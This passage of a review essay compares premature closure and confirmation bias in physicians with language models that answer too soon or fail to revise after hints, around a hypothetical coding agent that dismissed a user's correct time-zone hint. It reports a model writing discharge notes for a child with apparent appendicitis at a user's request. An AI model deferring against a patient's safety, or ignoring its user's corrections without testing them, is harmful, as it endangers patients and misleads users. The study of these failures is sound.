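The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet started clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Some versions of the cases contained a misleading finding, a conspicuous detail that suggests the wrong disease. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has pain in the upper abdomen. His heavy drinking, irregular liver, and blood tests point to cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier suggests that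 the cancer has returned. Each student saw four cases without a misleading finding, four with one at the start, and four with one at the end, and never saw the same case twice. Two experts scored each diagnosis as right (1), partly right (0.5), or wrong (0).

| Misleading finding | Average accuracy | Rate of errors that match the finding | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
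| At the start | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

The misleading finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared in the case, and the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 was not statistically significant. Students read significantly faster than normal only when the finding came first, which works out to about 87 seconds instead of 98 for a 200-word case. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure and as evidence that an early finding does not cause hypotheses to compete. They accept that confirmation bias could have the same effect, since students who read on mainly to verify their first idea might also read faster.

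The early-closure view does not easily explain the results for late findings. Students who met the misleading finding last had already read the evidence for the right disease, and they did not read significantly faster than normal. Yet they gave the diagnosis it suggested almost as often as students who met it first, so the error did not depend on cutting their reading short. The claim that only early findings speed up reading is also uncertain, because the average for late findings is exactly halfway between the other two averages, and the researchers report no test of early against late. They also do not report whether the cases that students hurried through were the ones they got wrong, which would have to be true for the early-closure view to hold.

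Al Essa and colleagues may have enlarged the effect by telling students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and by adding that "the first impression is often correct". Even with nothing misleading in the case, the students scored only 0.27, so they may not have known the diseases well enough. The researchers also say that lack of knowledge can make people susceptible to bias.

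### What physicians do when something contradicts them

*Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* (Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2010) followed 16 physicians at a Brazilian hospital. Unlike the students, whose diagnoses no one questioned, these physicians sometimes faced objections from patients and colleagues. The researchers recorded 20 appointments, 16 discussions between specialists and 10 interviews. After the first four transcripts, they limited the study to complex cases because the physicians' hypotheses never changed in routine ones.

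The physicians asked standard questions until a pattern suggested a disease, and then looked for signs that would confirm it. They did not look for contrary evidence. When a patient or colleague supplied some, they first tried to refute it and considered other hypotheses only if that failed. One heart surgeon disregarded a patient's leg cramps because they did not fit the suspected disease. A cardiologist explained that a patient may report shortness of breath (dyspnea) when it "is really not dyspnea". Colleagues' objections were harder to dismiss than patients'.

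Of the medical evidence here, this most resembles how the payment agent treated the hint. The physicians engaged with contrary information, even if only to rebut it. Those who had faced several objections grew less confident and delayed their decision even after answering every one. A paediatrician spoke of a diagnosis with "too many 'almost wrong' things" around it. Confirmation bias describes this behaviour better than premature closure does.

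Ferreira and colleagues defend the habit as efficient in a busy clinic. They did not check whether the diagnoses were right, so their study can't distinguish unwarranted dismissals from sound ones. The physicians also recruited one another, so the group is a poor basis for estimating how common the habit is.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments that measured how often family physicians in England changed their minds. In the first, 194 physicians read short descriptions of two patients, diagnosed each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. After receiving further details, they changed their initial diagnosis 48.45% of the time.

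The experiments did not measure resistance to correction, because none of the new details amounted to a correction. The rate of about half came from details that the researchers had made ambiguous, so that they fitted the first diagnosis but could also suggest others. The researchers also counted physicians who merely added a second diagnosis as having changed. In the second experiment, physicians could request up to seven further details that the researchers had written to favour no diagnosis, and they changed 17.34% of their diagnoses. A new group of physicians changed 18.9% in the third experiment, which used the same patients.

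In all three experiments, physicians who were more certain at first were less likely to change their diagnosis. Each extra point of certainty was associated with about 20% lower odds of a change in the first experiment and about 32% lower odds in the second. More certain physicians also requested fewer details and rated the supposedly neutral ones as stronger support for what they already thought. The early-closure view predicts all of this, but sound reasoning could also explain some of it, since a physician with good grounds for certainty has less reason to search or switch. The ratings are harder to justify this way, but the details may not have been neutral, because physicians rated the same ones as much better support for irritable bowel syndrome than for bowel cancer (7.29 against 3.16 out of 10).

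### Models that answer too soon

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the medical term "premature closure" to language models. They define it as giving an answer or guidance when the safer response would be to ask, abstain, refuse or refer the patient for urgent care. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

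In one test, researchers removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice medical questions they gave to models. Although the instructions allowed the models to abstain, they chose a wrong option on 53 to 82% of the altered questions, depending on the model and the question set. Exam questions normally have a right answer, so choosing the least bad option may reflect exam-taking habits as much as haste.

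The tests with open-ended questions are more informative. When a question lacked necessary details but showed no sign of danger, as in a patient's account of recurrent hand tremors, the models committed to an answer too soon in 73 to 96% of cases. When details were missing but there were signs of an emergency, they did so in only 5 to 36% of cases. The models can evidently hold back, but they do so mainly when the question looks dangerous.

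Some of what Handler and colleagues count as premature closure is a different failure. In one deliberately misleading query, the user describes a child with strong signs of appendicitis and tells the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. In some responses, the model named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but wrote the notes anyway. It had the right hypothesis but deferred to the user when it should not have, which is close to the opposite of the payment agent's fault.

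In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made models gather the evidence themselves. They tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a benchmark of 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, from the first visit through the early days on a ward to planning long-term treatment. In each round, the model can request results one at a time before it commits to a diagnosis and a treatment.

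The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which held the genetic results that often determine the treatment. This is good evidence that the models stopped searching too early. Models that obtained more of the information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), although better models may both ask for more and know more. Refusals could also explain part of the decline, because about 15% of all requests were for results not yet available in that round, and a model may not have asked again after being refused.

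There is less evidence that the models clung to wrong diagnoses. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. But the standard for a fully right diagnosis rose as each case went on. In one case, models correctly identified a bone marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute leukaemia in the third, but earned only partial credit because they left out the full subtype and risk group. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models mostly got stuck at a level of detail rather than on a wrong disease. The rising standard also helps explain why 156 of the 307 diagnoses that were right in the first round were no longer fully right in the third.

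Models differed greatly in how well they recovered. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong initial diagnoses, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but they make it hard to argue that language models in general can't revise. Another model reviewed 1,008 reasoning traces from the benchmark and found biases or other reasoning errors in only 8.8%. Premature closure and anchoring were among the most common, but most of the wrong diagnoses must have come from traces in which the reviewing model flagged no errors.

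A model can also receive evidence in pieces that it did not request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one math problem, for example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs Jay wants and how fast they melt.

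Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. The same fragments in a single message gave 95.1% of the normal score, so lost information doesn't explain the drop. Laban and Hayashi attribute it partly to early guesses, where the model fills in missing details, offers a full solution, and then builds on that solution even when later messages conflict with it. In the coding and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth.

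That comparison shows only a correlation, and the design may exaggerate it. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a successful first attempt may have counted as late because nothing came after it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) raises a different objection, that a tentative early answer is not simply an error and that the simulated users never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. A real user who saw the model assume the wrong number of snowballs would probably point it out.

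### From stopping early to rejecting a hint

Most of this evidence concerns reasoners committing too soon, which is a separate failure from refusing to revise. The two differ in what the reasoner encountered after forming its first hypothesis.

| Study | What came after the first hypothesis | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Ly and colleagues | Whatever tests the physician chose to order | Less search for an alternative |
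| Al Essa and colleagues | Findings that fitted another disease | Faster reading and more wrong diagnoses |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Objections from patients and colleagues | Attempts to refute before revising |
| Kourtidis and colleagues | Ambiguous or neutral details | Fewer changes when certainty was high |
| Handler and colleagues | Nothing | Answers given too soon |
| Braitsch and colleagues | Results the model had to request | A shrinking search, with mixed evidence on revision |
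| Laban and Hayashi | New requirements, without any objection | Poor recovery after early attempts |

Only the physicians in Ferreira and colleagues' study faced someone who disagreed with them. The new doctors in the simulated emergencies also received hints from a nurse or the patient, but the assessors treated ignoring a hint as a sign of confirmation bias, not premature closure. Under that scheme, the payment agent's response to its user would not count as premature closure.

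A reasoner that stops early lacks an alternative because it has not looked for one. A hint such as "check the time zone conversion" supplies the alternative, so the agent does not have to search for it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), which studies how to repair failed conversations, notes that models have trouble correcting themselves without outside feedback but can often correct an error once they know where it is. This supports the idea that models fail mainly at searching, but it makes the payment agent's behavior harder to explain, because its user had told it where to look.

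A defender of the view can reply that a reasoner with a settled answer barely takes in the hint, much as the students in Al Essa and colleagues' study hurried through the rest of the case. The analogy with models is loose, because a model processes its whole context for every token and can't skim a message. The closest equivalent to reading time is what the model does next, such as how many results it requests or whether it opens the conversion code. The dwindling requests in OncoRounds are evidence of this kind, but the models there weren't given hints.

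One of Laban and Hayashi's experiments also suggests a cause besides an abandoned search. They added a final message that restated every requirement and let the model answer again. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same requirements in one message with no earlier conversation. Because the final message contained all the information, the model had nothing left to search for when it answered again, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

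Taken alone, the early-closure view predicts that a reasoner will do better if it spends longer looking for alternatives, even if it learns nothing new about the subject and trusts other people no more than before. Handler and colleagues found some support for this when they instructed models to abstain if uncertain and to ask if context was missing. When the right answer was not among the options, the models had chosen a wrong one about 70% of the time on average, and with the instructions they did so 48% of the time. When the right answer was among the options, four of the five models lost almost no accuracy, though Grok 3 lost more.

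Longer reasoning did not have the same benefit in Laban and Hayashi's conversations, where the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did about as badly as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and the researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions that could be wrong. If so, extra effort helps only when the model uses it to consider alternatives.

Even a list of alternatives can reassure a reasoner instead of widening the search. After physicians had given a diagnosis, Kourtidis and colleagues showed some of them a list of possible diagnoses. Physicians changed their diagnosis in 9.4% of cases when the list included it, compared with 18.9% when the researchers left it off and 18.0% when there was no list. Telling the payment agent to think again might likewise lead it to reaffirm its first hypothesis. If early closure is the whole problem, requiring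 the agent to test at least one rival cause before its first edit should work better, and should help even without a user to offer a hint.

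## The case that the reasoner lacks the knowledge to use the correction

Testing a rival cause helps only if the reasoner can recognise it. The payment agent might read every line of the conversion code and find nothing wrong, because it doesn't realise what the conversion does to evening payments. It would then go back to the collision theory. The agent would have looked where the user told it to look and failed to understand what it saw, though a reader of its log might mistake this for stubbornness.

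In medicine, the main defenders of this explanation are Geoffrey Norman, Henk Schmidt, Sílvia Mamede and their colleagues. They argue that what looks like bias is often a lack of knowledge, above all knowledge of *discriminating findings*, which make one disease much more likely than others that resemble it. In the woman with heart failure whose breathlessness came from a clot in the lung, the single swollen calf pointed towards a clot, since heart failure usually swells both legs. A physician who doesn't know this, and knows only that heart failure causes swelling, will blame the heart, and a reviewer may later call that confirmation bias.

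Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, describe two processes in diagnosis. One rapidly retrieves possible diagnoses, largely from experience, and the other slowly and consciously applies formal knowledge. Both depend on what the physician knows, so a gap in that knowledge can produce a bad first guess and keep the physician from catching it. Al Essa, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues therefore treat premature closure as a result of confidence in a wrong idea, not as a bias in its own right.

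Graber and colleagues' review of 100 diagnostic errors seems to contradict this, since it attributed only about 3% of them to missing knowledge. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, reply that such reviews show what went wrong but not why. One physician in that review diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient with a high but stable white cell count and a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers concluded that the physician had given one finding too much weight. But a physician who didn't know that the marrow disorder can cause such a count would have made the same mistake.

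### Knowledge that protects against misleading cues

*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested whether added knowledge could protect physicians from availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Ninety-one residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals each spent two hours on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For every case, they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out the findings that distinguished one diagnosis from another, and compared their answers with those of four experts.

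A week later, the residents judged how likely a suggested diagnosis was in each of several cases. One case, of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, served as the misleading cue. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes. Each resident had trained on only one of the two groups of diseases, so the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fall into four cells.

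| Training | Cases resembling the disease just seen | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| On the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The misleading cue lowered residents' scores by 0.12 on diseases they had not trained on and by only 0.01 on diseases they had. The researchers reported a harm of 0.17 for residents without the training, but that is the difference between 0.24 and 0.41, which includes some of the benefit of training. Without the training, residents also gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often, an average of 0.60 times in three cases compared with 0.30.

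Training significantly raised accuracy only on cases with a misleading cue, from 0.24 to 0.40. The gain on the other cases, from 0.36 to 0.41, could easily be chance. If missing knowledge were the whole problem, training should have helped about equally on both kinds of case. Instead, it seems to have helped residents recover after the cue misled them, which means that the cue and the gap in knowledge together caused the errors.

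In their other experiment, Mamede and colleagues measured knowledge instead of teaching it. At a Rotterdam hospital, 62 residents diagnosed eight cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just read about. They then saw the name of each disease followed by 24 findings, one at a time, and had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers split the residents in half by their accuracy on the findings that distinguish similar diseases from one another. The less knowledgeable half wrongly diagnosed the disease they had read about in an average of 0.97 of the four look-alike cases, compared with 0.35 for the more knowledgeable half.

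The two halves had similar clinical experience and spent almost the same time on each of these cases, about 79 seconds. Longer thinking therefore doesn't explain why the better-informed residents resisted the cue. Both halves spent about four seconds longer on these cases than on the others, so even residents who answered wrongly may have sensed a difficulty they didn't know enough to resolve.

This second result is weaker than the first. The residents' knowledge was not experimentally manipulated, so those who knew more may also have been better reasoners. In the less knowledgeable half, misleading diagnoses rose from 0.61 without a cue to 0.97 with one, but this rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

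### Experts disagree about which biases they see

Much of the case for early closure comes from reviewers who read about an error and name the bias behind it. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether experts can do this reliably. The researchers gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of a doctor working through a case and asked them to mark on a list which biases were present. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half the accounts and wrong in the other half.

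The physicians agreed on each bias barely more than chance would predict, if at all. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. But the outcome strongly affected how many biases they reported, with an average of 1.75 when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

Inexperience with the subject probably does not explain the disagreement, because Zwaan and colleagues recruited members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. But they chose ambiguous cases, and experts might agree more about obvious ones. The errors that reach a hospital's review board probably include both kinds.

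The result weakens any study that labels biases after the fact, including Graber and colleagues' review and the simulated emergencies in which assessors saw premature closure in most sessions. It also applies when a language model labels the biases in an agent's log, particularly if the log shows that the agent failed. Ly and colleagues' evidence from emergency departments is safer because they recorded which tests physicians ordered rather than guessing what the physicians were thinking.

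Unreliable labels may also help explain why published rates of bias vary so much. In *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) compared three studies that each looked for many biases, in which rates of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%. Differences in the studies' tasks and participants could also contribute to this variation.

A reasoner who shows a bias may also lack knowledge. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents presented their own past cases and named an average of 3.7 biases in each, but 11 of the residents also named a gap in their knowledge. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) describes a chart review of consecutive patients with a chronic lung disease, whether or not anything had gone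 wrong. The review identified insufficient knowledge as the main cause of substandard care.

### Why debiasing trials are the better test

Trials can separate the two explanations by removing one suspected cause at a time. If physicians have the knowledge but stop too soon, a course on biases or a prompt to look again should improve their accuracy, even though neither teaches them medicine. If they lack the knowledge, these measures should fail, but supplying the relevant facts should work.

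In this test, a success would be stronger evidence than a failure. If a course on biases alone made physicians more accurate, missing knowledge could not easily explain the improvement, whereas a failed course might not have changed how anyone thought. *The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that fast, intuitive thinking "is not readily educable". If Kahneman is right, biases could cause most errors even if courses about them did little good. Failed trials are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that training can remove biases than against the existence of biases.

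"Debiasing" also covers three different kinds of intervention: teaching people about biases, telling them to think again, and giving them particular alternatives or facts to check a case against. A checklist can do any of these, depending on its contents.

#### Teaching people about biases

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues studied 191 final-year medical students in Canada. During an emergency medicine placement, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases and *cognitive forcing strategies*, which are habits of stopping to check for a bias. The other 46 used the time for private study. More than three weeks later, all of them took a test that included six relevant cases.

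In two cases, the common diagnosis was wrong and an uncommon one was right. Among both the trained students and the others, 45% found the right one. Two other cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a heart attack together with an irregular heartbeat, and 52% of the trained students looked for the second, compared with 48% of the others. The last two cases had only one correct diagnosis, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others incorrectly named a second.

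The imaginary diagnoses are the most useful result for the knowledge account. These students were often willing to keep looking after finding one answer, but they could not tell whether there was anything more to find, and more searching would not have fixed that.

The trial was not randomised, since the first eight groups of students got the seminar and the next three did not. It also had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was large, about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

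*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) summarises the clearest result in the other direction, a randomised trial on bipolar disorder in children. Mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases designed to provoke those cognitive errors. The review gives no effect size. Because the course was built around one disorder, it may also have taught participants to recognise that disorder, in which case its success would fit the knowledge account as well.

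Hartigan and colleagues also report that a mnemonic checklist meant to make medical students examine their own thinking improved their decisions on written cases. But a workshop for family medicine residents did not make them better at recognising when they were at risk of bias in the clinic.

Many evaluations of debiasing courses do not measure diagnostic accuracy. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, gave a 30-minute lecture to 14 new residents. The number who rated their knowledge of biases as good or extensive rose from five to twelve, and all 14 expected to change how they practised. Ginsburg did not test whether they diagnosed more accurately. A year later, Norman still saw little evidence that teaching people to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors.

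#### Telling people to think again

O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a prompt with the acronym SLOW. After each of ten online cases, doctors in one group had to consider whether they were **s**ure, what was **l**acking, whether the **o**pposite might be true, and what the **w**orst case would be. The control group did the same cases without the prompt.

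Doctors with the prompt got an average of 2.8 cases right, and those without it got 3.1. The 95% confidence interval excludes a benefit larger than about half a case in ten. But the trial had serious problems. About 300 people started but only about 75 gave usable answers, fewer than half the number O'Sullivan and Schofield had calculated they needed. The prompt also didn't measurably slow the doctors down, so the trial can't show what slower thinking would have achieved.

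In separate interviews with 20 students and doctors, those who used the prompt liked it. It sometimes led them to a safer plan for the patient even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. The interviewees rarely changed their answers, though they did so slightly more often with the prompt.

O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote the trial's cases to require no advanced knowledge, yet doctors of every rank made errors, and accuracy did not differ detectably between ranks. This counts somewhat against the knowledge account, but only seven senior doctors took part, and some cases tested statistical reasoning, which ward experience may not improve.

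Simply telling physicians to slow down has worked no better. Hartigan and colleagues describe a trial in which residents given this instruction spent longer on their cases but were no more accurate. The knowledge account predicts this result, because extra time does not add to what a physician knows.

#### Giving people something to check against

In structured reflection, a physician goes back to the case and lists the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that oppose it, and those that should be present but are not. The physician then does the same for each alternative before deciding again. Physicians receive no new facts, but the procedure makes them retrieve the facts they already know.

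In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues with 36 Dutch residents, reflection counteracted the errors that earlier look-alike cases had caused. In another of their experiments, deliberate analysis made residents, but not medical students, more accurate on complex cases. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may require adequate background knowledge, which fits Mamede's view. They add that the residents may simply have benefited from the extra time.

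Sibbald and colleagues describe the benefits of structured reflection as small but reasonably consistent. They also point out that it takes a lot of effort, works only when the physician can reread the case, and fails when physicians choose which cases to review. In the experiment behind this last point, residents could revisit any case, but they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of the cases they had got wrong. The residents needed someone else to tell them where to look, as a user does when giving an agent a hint.

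Checklists can supply some of the missing knowledge. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) separates *content-specific* checklists, which list diagnoses to consider or features to examine, from *process-focused* ones, which prompt more careful thinking. In one study from its summary table, *Content-Specific Checklists*, heart specialists in training averaged 0.39 errors per electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) with a checklist and 1.04 without one. In another, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could gather more information while using it. A list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference when primary care physicians used it with real patients.

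Sibbald and colleagues compared the two types of checklist. They randomly assigned 61 trainees to three groups and had them read 20 ECGs, half of which came with misleading features. One group then checked its readings against questions such as whether bias had affected its judgement. Another used a list of features to inspect, such as heart rate and rhythm. The control group was told only to check carefully. Both checklist groups made slightly fewer errors than the control group, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

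The difference between levels of training suggests that knowledge matters, although the checklist results seem at first to count against both explanations. First-year residents averaged 1.52 errors per ECG, compared with 0.60 for the heart specialists in training, a far larger difference than either checklist made. A checklist item such as "rhythm" reminds a reader to look at the rhythm but doesn't teach them to recognise an abnormal one. All three groups had also just had the same lesson on reading ECGs, so the content checklist may have had less to add.

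In an earlier comparison that Sibbald and colleagues cite, medical students made fewer errors with a list of possible diagnoses, but not with a checklist about biases. The improvement was small, and it appeared on easy cases in one group of students and on difficult cases in another.

Specific knowledge therefore has the best support of the three, mainly from the Brazilian trial and some of the checklist studies. Teaching people about biases has usually failed to improve accuracy in studies that measured it, though the bipolar trial is the main exception. Telling people to think again has little support unless the instruction directs them to particular findings and alternatives, as structured reflection does. Reviews of all these interventions generally report small to medium gains, almost all on written cases. Nobody knows how much the interventions would help real patients.

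### Hints that a model cannot use

According to the knowledge account, a hint is useless to a model that can't see what follows from it. If the payment agent can't work out how the conversion could make a test pass on some runs and fail on others, the hint will look irrelevant.

If reasoners fail because they lack the knowledge to use a correction, more capable models should fail less often. The gaps between strong and weak models in Tan and colleagues' test of user edits and in Braitsch and colleagues' cancer cases fit this prediction. But a more capable model may also search for longer, or judge better which users to believe, so the other explanations predict much the same trend.

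An older comparison doesn't follow the trend. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) gave ChatGPT the written cases from five earlier experiments with a total of 265 medical residents. Misleading details in the patient's history, or descriptions of a patient's disruptive behaviour, lowered the residents' accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The same material lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 by 21 points and that of its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, by only 9.

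In one of these cases, a patient with stomach cancer also took painkillers that can cause ulcers and had a father with an ulcer. Some residents diagnosed an ulcer, and ChatGPT made errors of the same kind. Across the cases in that experiment, GPT-4 was right 58% of the time without a misleading detail, and the residents 54%. When the misleading detail came at the start, GPT-4 was right 25% of the time and the residents 39%. GPT-4 evidently missed some diagnoses that it knew enough to make.

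A defender of the knowledge account could answer that a model may recognise typical stomach cancer without knowing what distinguishes it from an ulcer. Schmidt and colleagues did not test for that knowledge. They also told the models to give diagnoses without explanations, so the models could not reason in writing, and both models are now old. Nobody corrected the models' answers, so the experiment concerns how a wrong hypothesis starts, not why it persists after a hint.

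The other kind of misleading cue, a look-alike case earlier in the conversation, lowered residents' accuracy by about 15 points but left GPT-4's unchanged. The comparison used only 12 test cases, but it suggests that what misleads a physician may not mislead a model.

The account also predicts that a fuller explanation will help more than a bare "that is wrong". The results with graded feedback in Jiang and colleagues' *Feedback Friction* match this prediction. But a fuller explanation also gives the model more reason to believe the correction and leaves it fewer answers to choose from, so the improvement doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge.

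Jiang and colleagues also found that different models got stuck on different questions. Missing knowledge could explain this, since models with different training will have different gaps, but so could chance, if each model happened to settle on different wrong answers. If missing knowledge were the cause, we might also expect models to resist correction most on obscure subjects, but the study's check on trivia questions did not show this. Ignorance of the subject also can't explain the repeated multiple-choice answers in the same study.

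The payment agent probably doesn't lack general knowledge, because any leading coding model can explain how a time zone conversion changes a date. It is more likely to lack facts about this particular program, such as which time zone the software converts to. It could find those facts by opening a file. If it doesn't, it lacks them because it stopped too early, so missing knowledge and stopping too early are two descriptions of the same failure.

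Researchers could check a model's knowledge much as Mamede and colleagues checked their residents'. In a fresh session, they could show the model the conversion code and the user's hint, then ask what would happen to a payment made in the evening. A wrong answer would support the knowledge account. If the model answered correctly but had ignored the same hint during its long session, something in that session would have kept it from using what it knew.

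Pagadala and colleagues ran a similar comparison, testing models with and without their own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Nemotron was less accurate when that answer was included, so on some questions it could use the correction if it had not already given a wrong answer.

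## The case that the hint did not deserve more weight

Users are often wrong about what is broken. An agent that dropped its explanation whenever a user suggested another would abandon many good explanations, so keeping one after a single hint may be the right response to weak evidence. The payment agent had some reason to suspect a collision, and the user's five-word message gave no reason to suspect the time zone. On this view, the agent gave the hint as much weight as such hints usually deserve, even though this one happened to be right.

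Whether that defence works depends on how confident the agent should have been in its own theory and how reliable the user is. Bayes' rule shows how the two combine.

### The payment test in numbers

For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

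Suppose the agent puts the probability of a collision at 0.80, of a time zone fault at 0.10 and of anything else at 0.10. Suppose also that a user would name the time zone with probability 0.6 if it were the cause and 0.1 if it were not. The "after the test" column adds a check the agent could run next, with only one process active so that nothing can collide. The test would still fail with probability 0.05 if a collision were the cause and 0.9 if it were not.

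| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the hint | After the hint | Likelihood of the test result | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Time zone | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

For the collision, the hint step is 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08. The three products add up to 0.15, and 0.08 / 0.15 is 0.53. The hint makes a time zone fault four times as probable as before, but a collision is still the most probable explanation, so an agent that replied "I still think it's a collision" would be right.

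That conclusion is sensitive to how often users wrongly name the time zone. If they did so only 5% of the time instead of 10%, the same hint would make the time zone the more likely cause, at 0.57 against 0.38. Whether the agent was stubborn can therefore depend on an error rate that neither the agent nor anyone reading its log is likely to know. The prior of 0.80 is also generous, because the agent's first repair had already failed when the user wrote. The repair itself may have been faulty, but its failure should still have lowered the agent's confidence in its theory before it saw the hint.

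### A hint calls for a test

It sometimes makes sense to act on a less probable explanation first. After the hint, there is a 40% chance that the fault lies in code the agent has never opened, and checking that code would take about a minute. Another round of edits to the collision code would take longer and would be wasted if the fault is in the unopened code.

The one-process run is a good check because either result would be informative. The agent should expect about a 45% chance that the failure persists, and that result would almost rule out a collision. If the failure disappeared, the probability of a collision would rise to 0.92, and the agent could justifiably return to its theory. For the check to be fair, the agent has to run it in the evening or change the clock.

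The hint matters, even though the test changes the probabilities more. Without the hint, the same test failure would have left the time zone and "other" tied at 0.41, and the agent would have known that its theory was probably wrong but not where to look.

Under Bayes' rule, an agent can therefore reasonably still favour the collision after the hint and run a test, but not keep favouring it after the test has failed with a single process running. The payment agent's belief may have been reasonable, but its next command was not, because it never ran a test.

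### Should a misleading finding mislead?

Norman defends Al Essa and colleagues' medical students on similar grounds. The researchers planted the old prostate cancer in the cirrhosis case as a distraction, but the students saw it as another finding, and it does make a recurrence more likely. Norman argues that a program applying Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of cancer because of this finding, and reports confirming this by having an AI model a Bayesian diagnosis of the case.

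If this argument is right, the finding should do equal damage at the start of a case and at the end, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. The students' diagnoses roughly fit this prediction, but their reading times are harder to explain, because they read significantly faster only when the finding came first. Norman concedes that the Bayesian program would show no difference between early and late placement. A confident reader under time pressure may have less to gain from reading on, but that explanation requires an assumption about the value of time that isn't part of Bayes' rule.

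Norman also doesn't say how much the finding should change the probabilities. A finding can raise the probability of cancer without making cancer the most likely diagnosis, especially in a heavy drinker with an irregular liver. If a correct calculation put cirrhosis at 70% without the finding and at 55% with it, the program would give the right diagnosis both times. Norman doesn't report the figures from the modelled case, so it is unclear whether the program would have made the students' mistake or only come closer to making it.

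The students' error rate is a poor guide to how well the same habit would work in practice, because the researchers deliberately used cases in which the conspicuous finding is misleading. In an ordinary clinic, a history of cancer is often a good reason to suspect cancer, so the habit may work well there. The same caution applies to tests such as *Feedback Friction*, where a model is told it is wrong only when its answer is incorrect.

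### Models that are asked for a posterior

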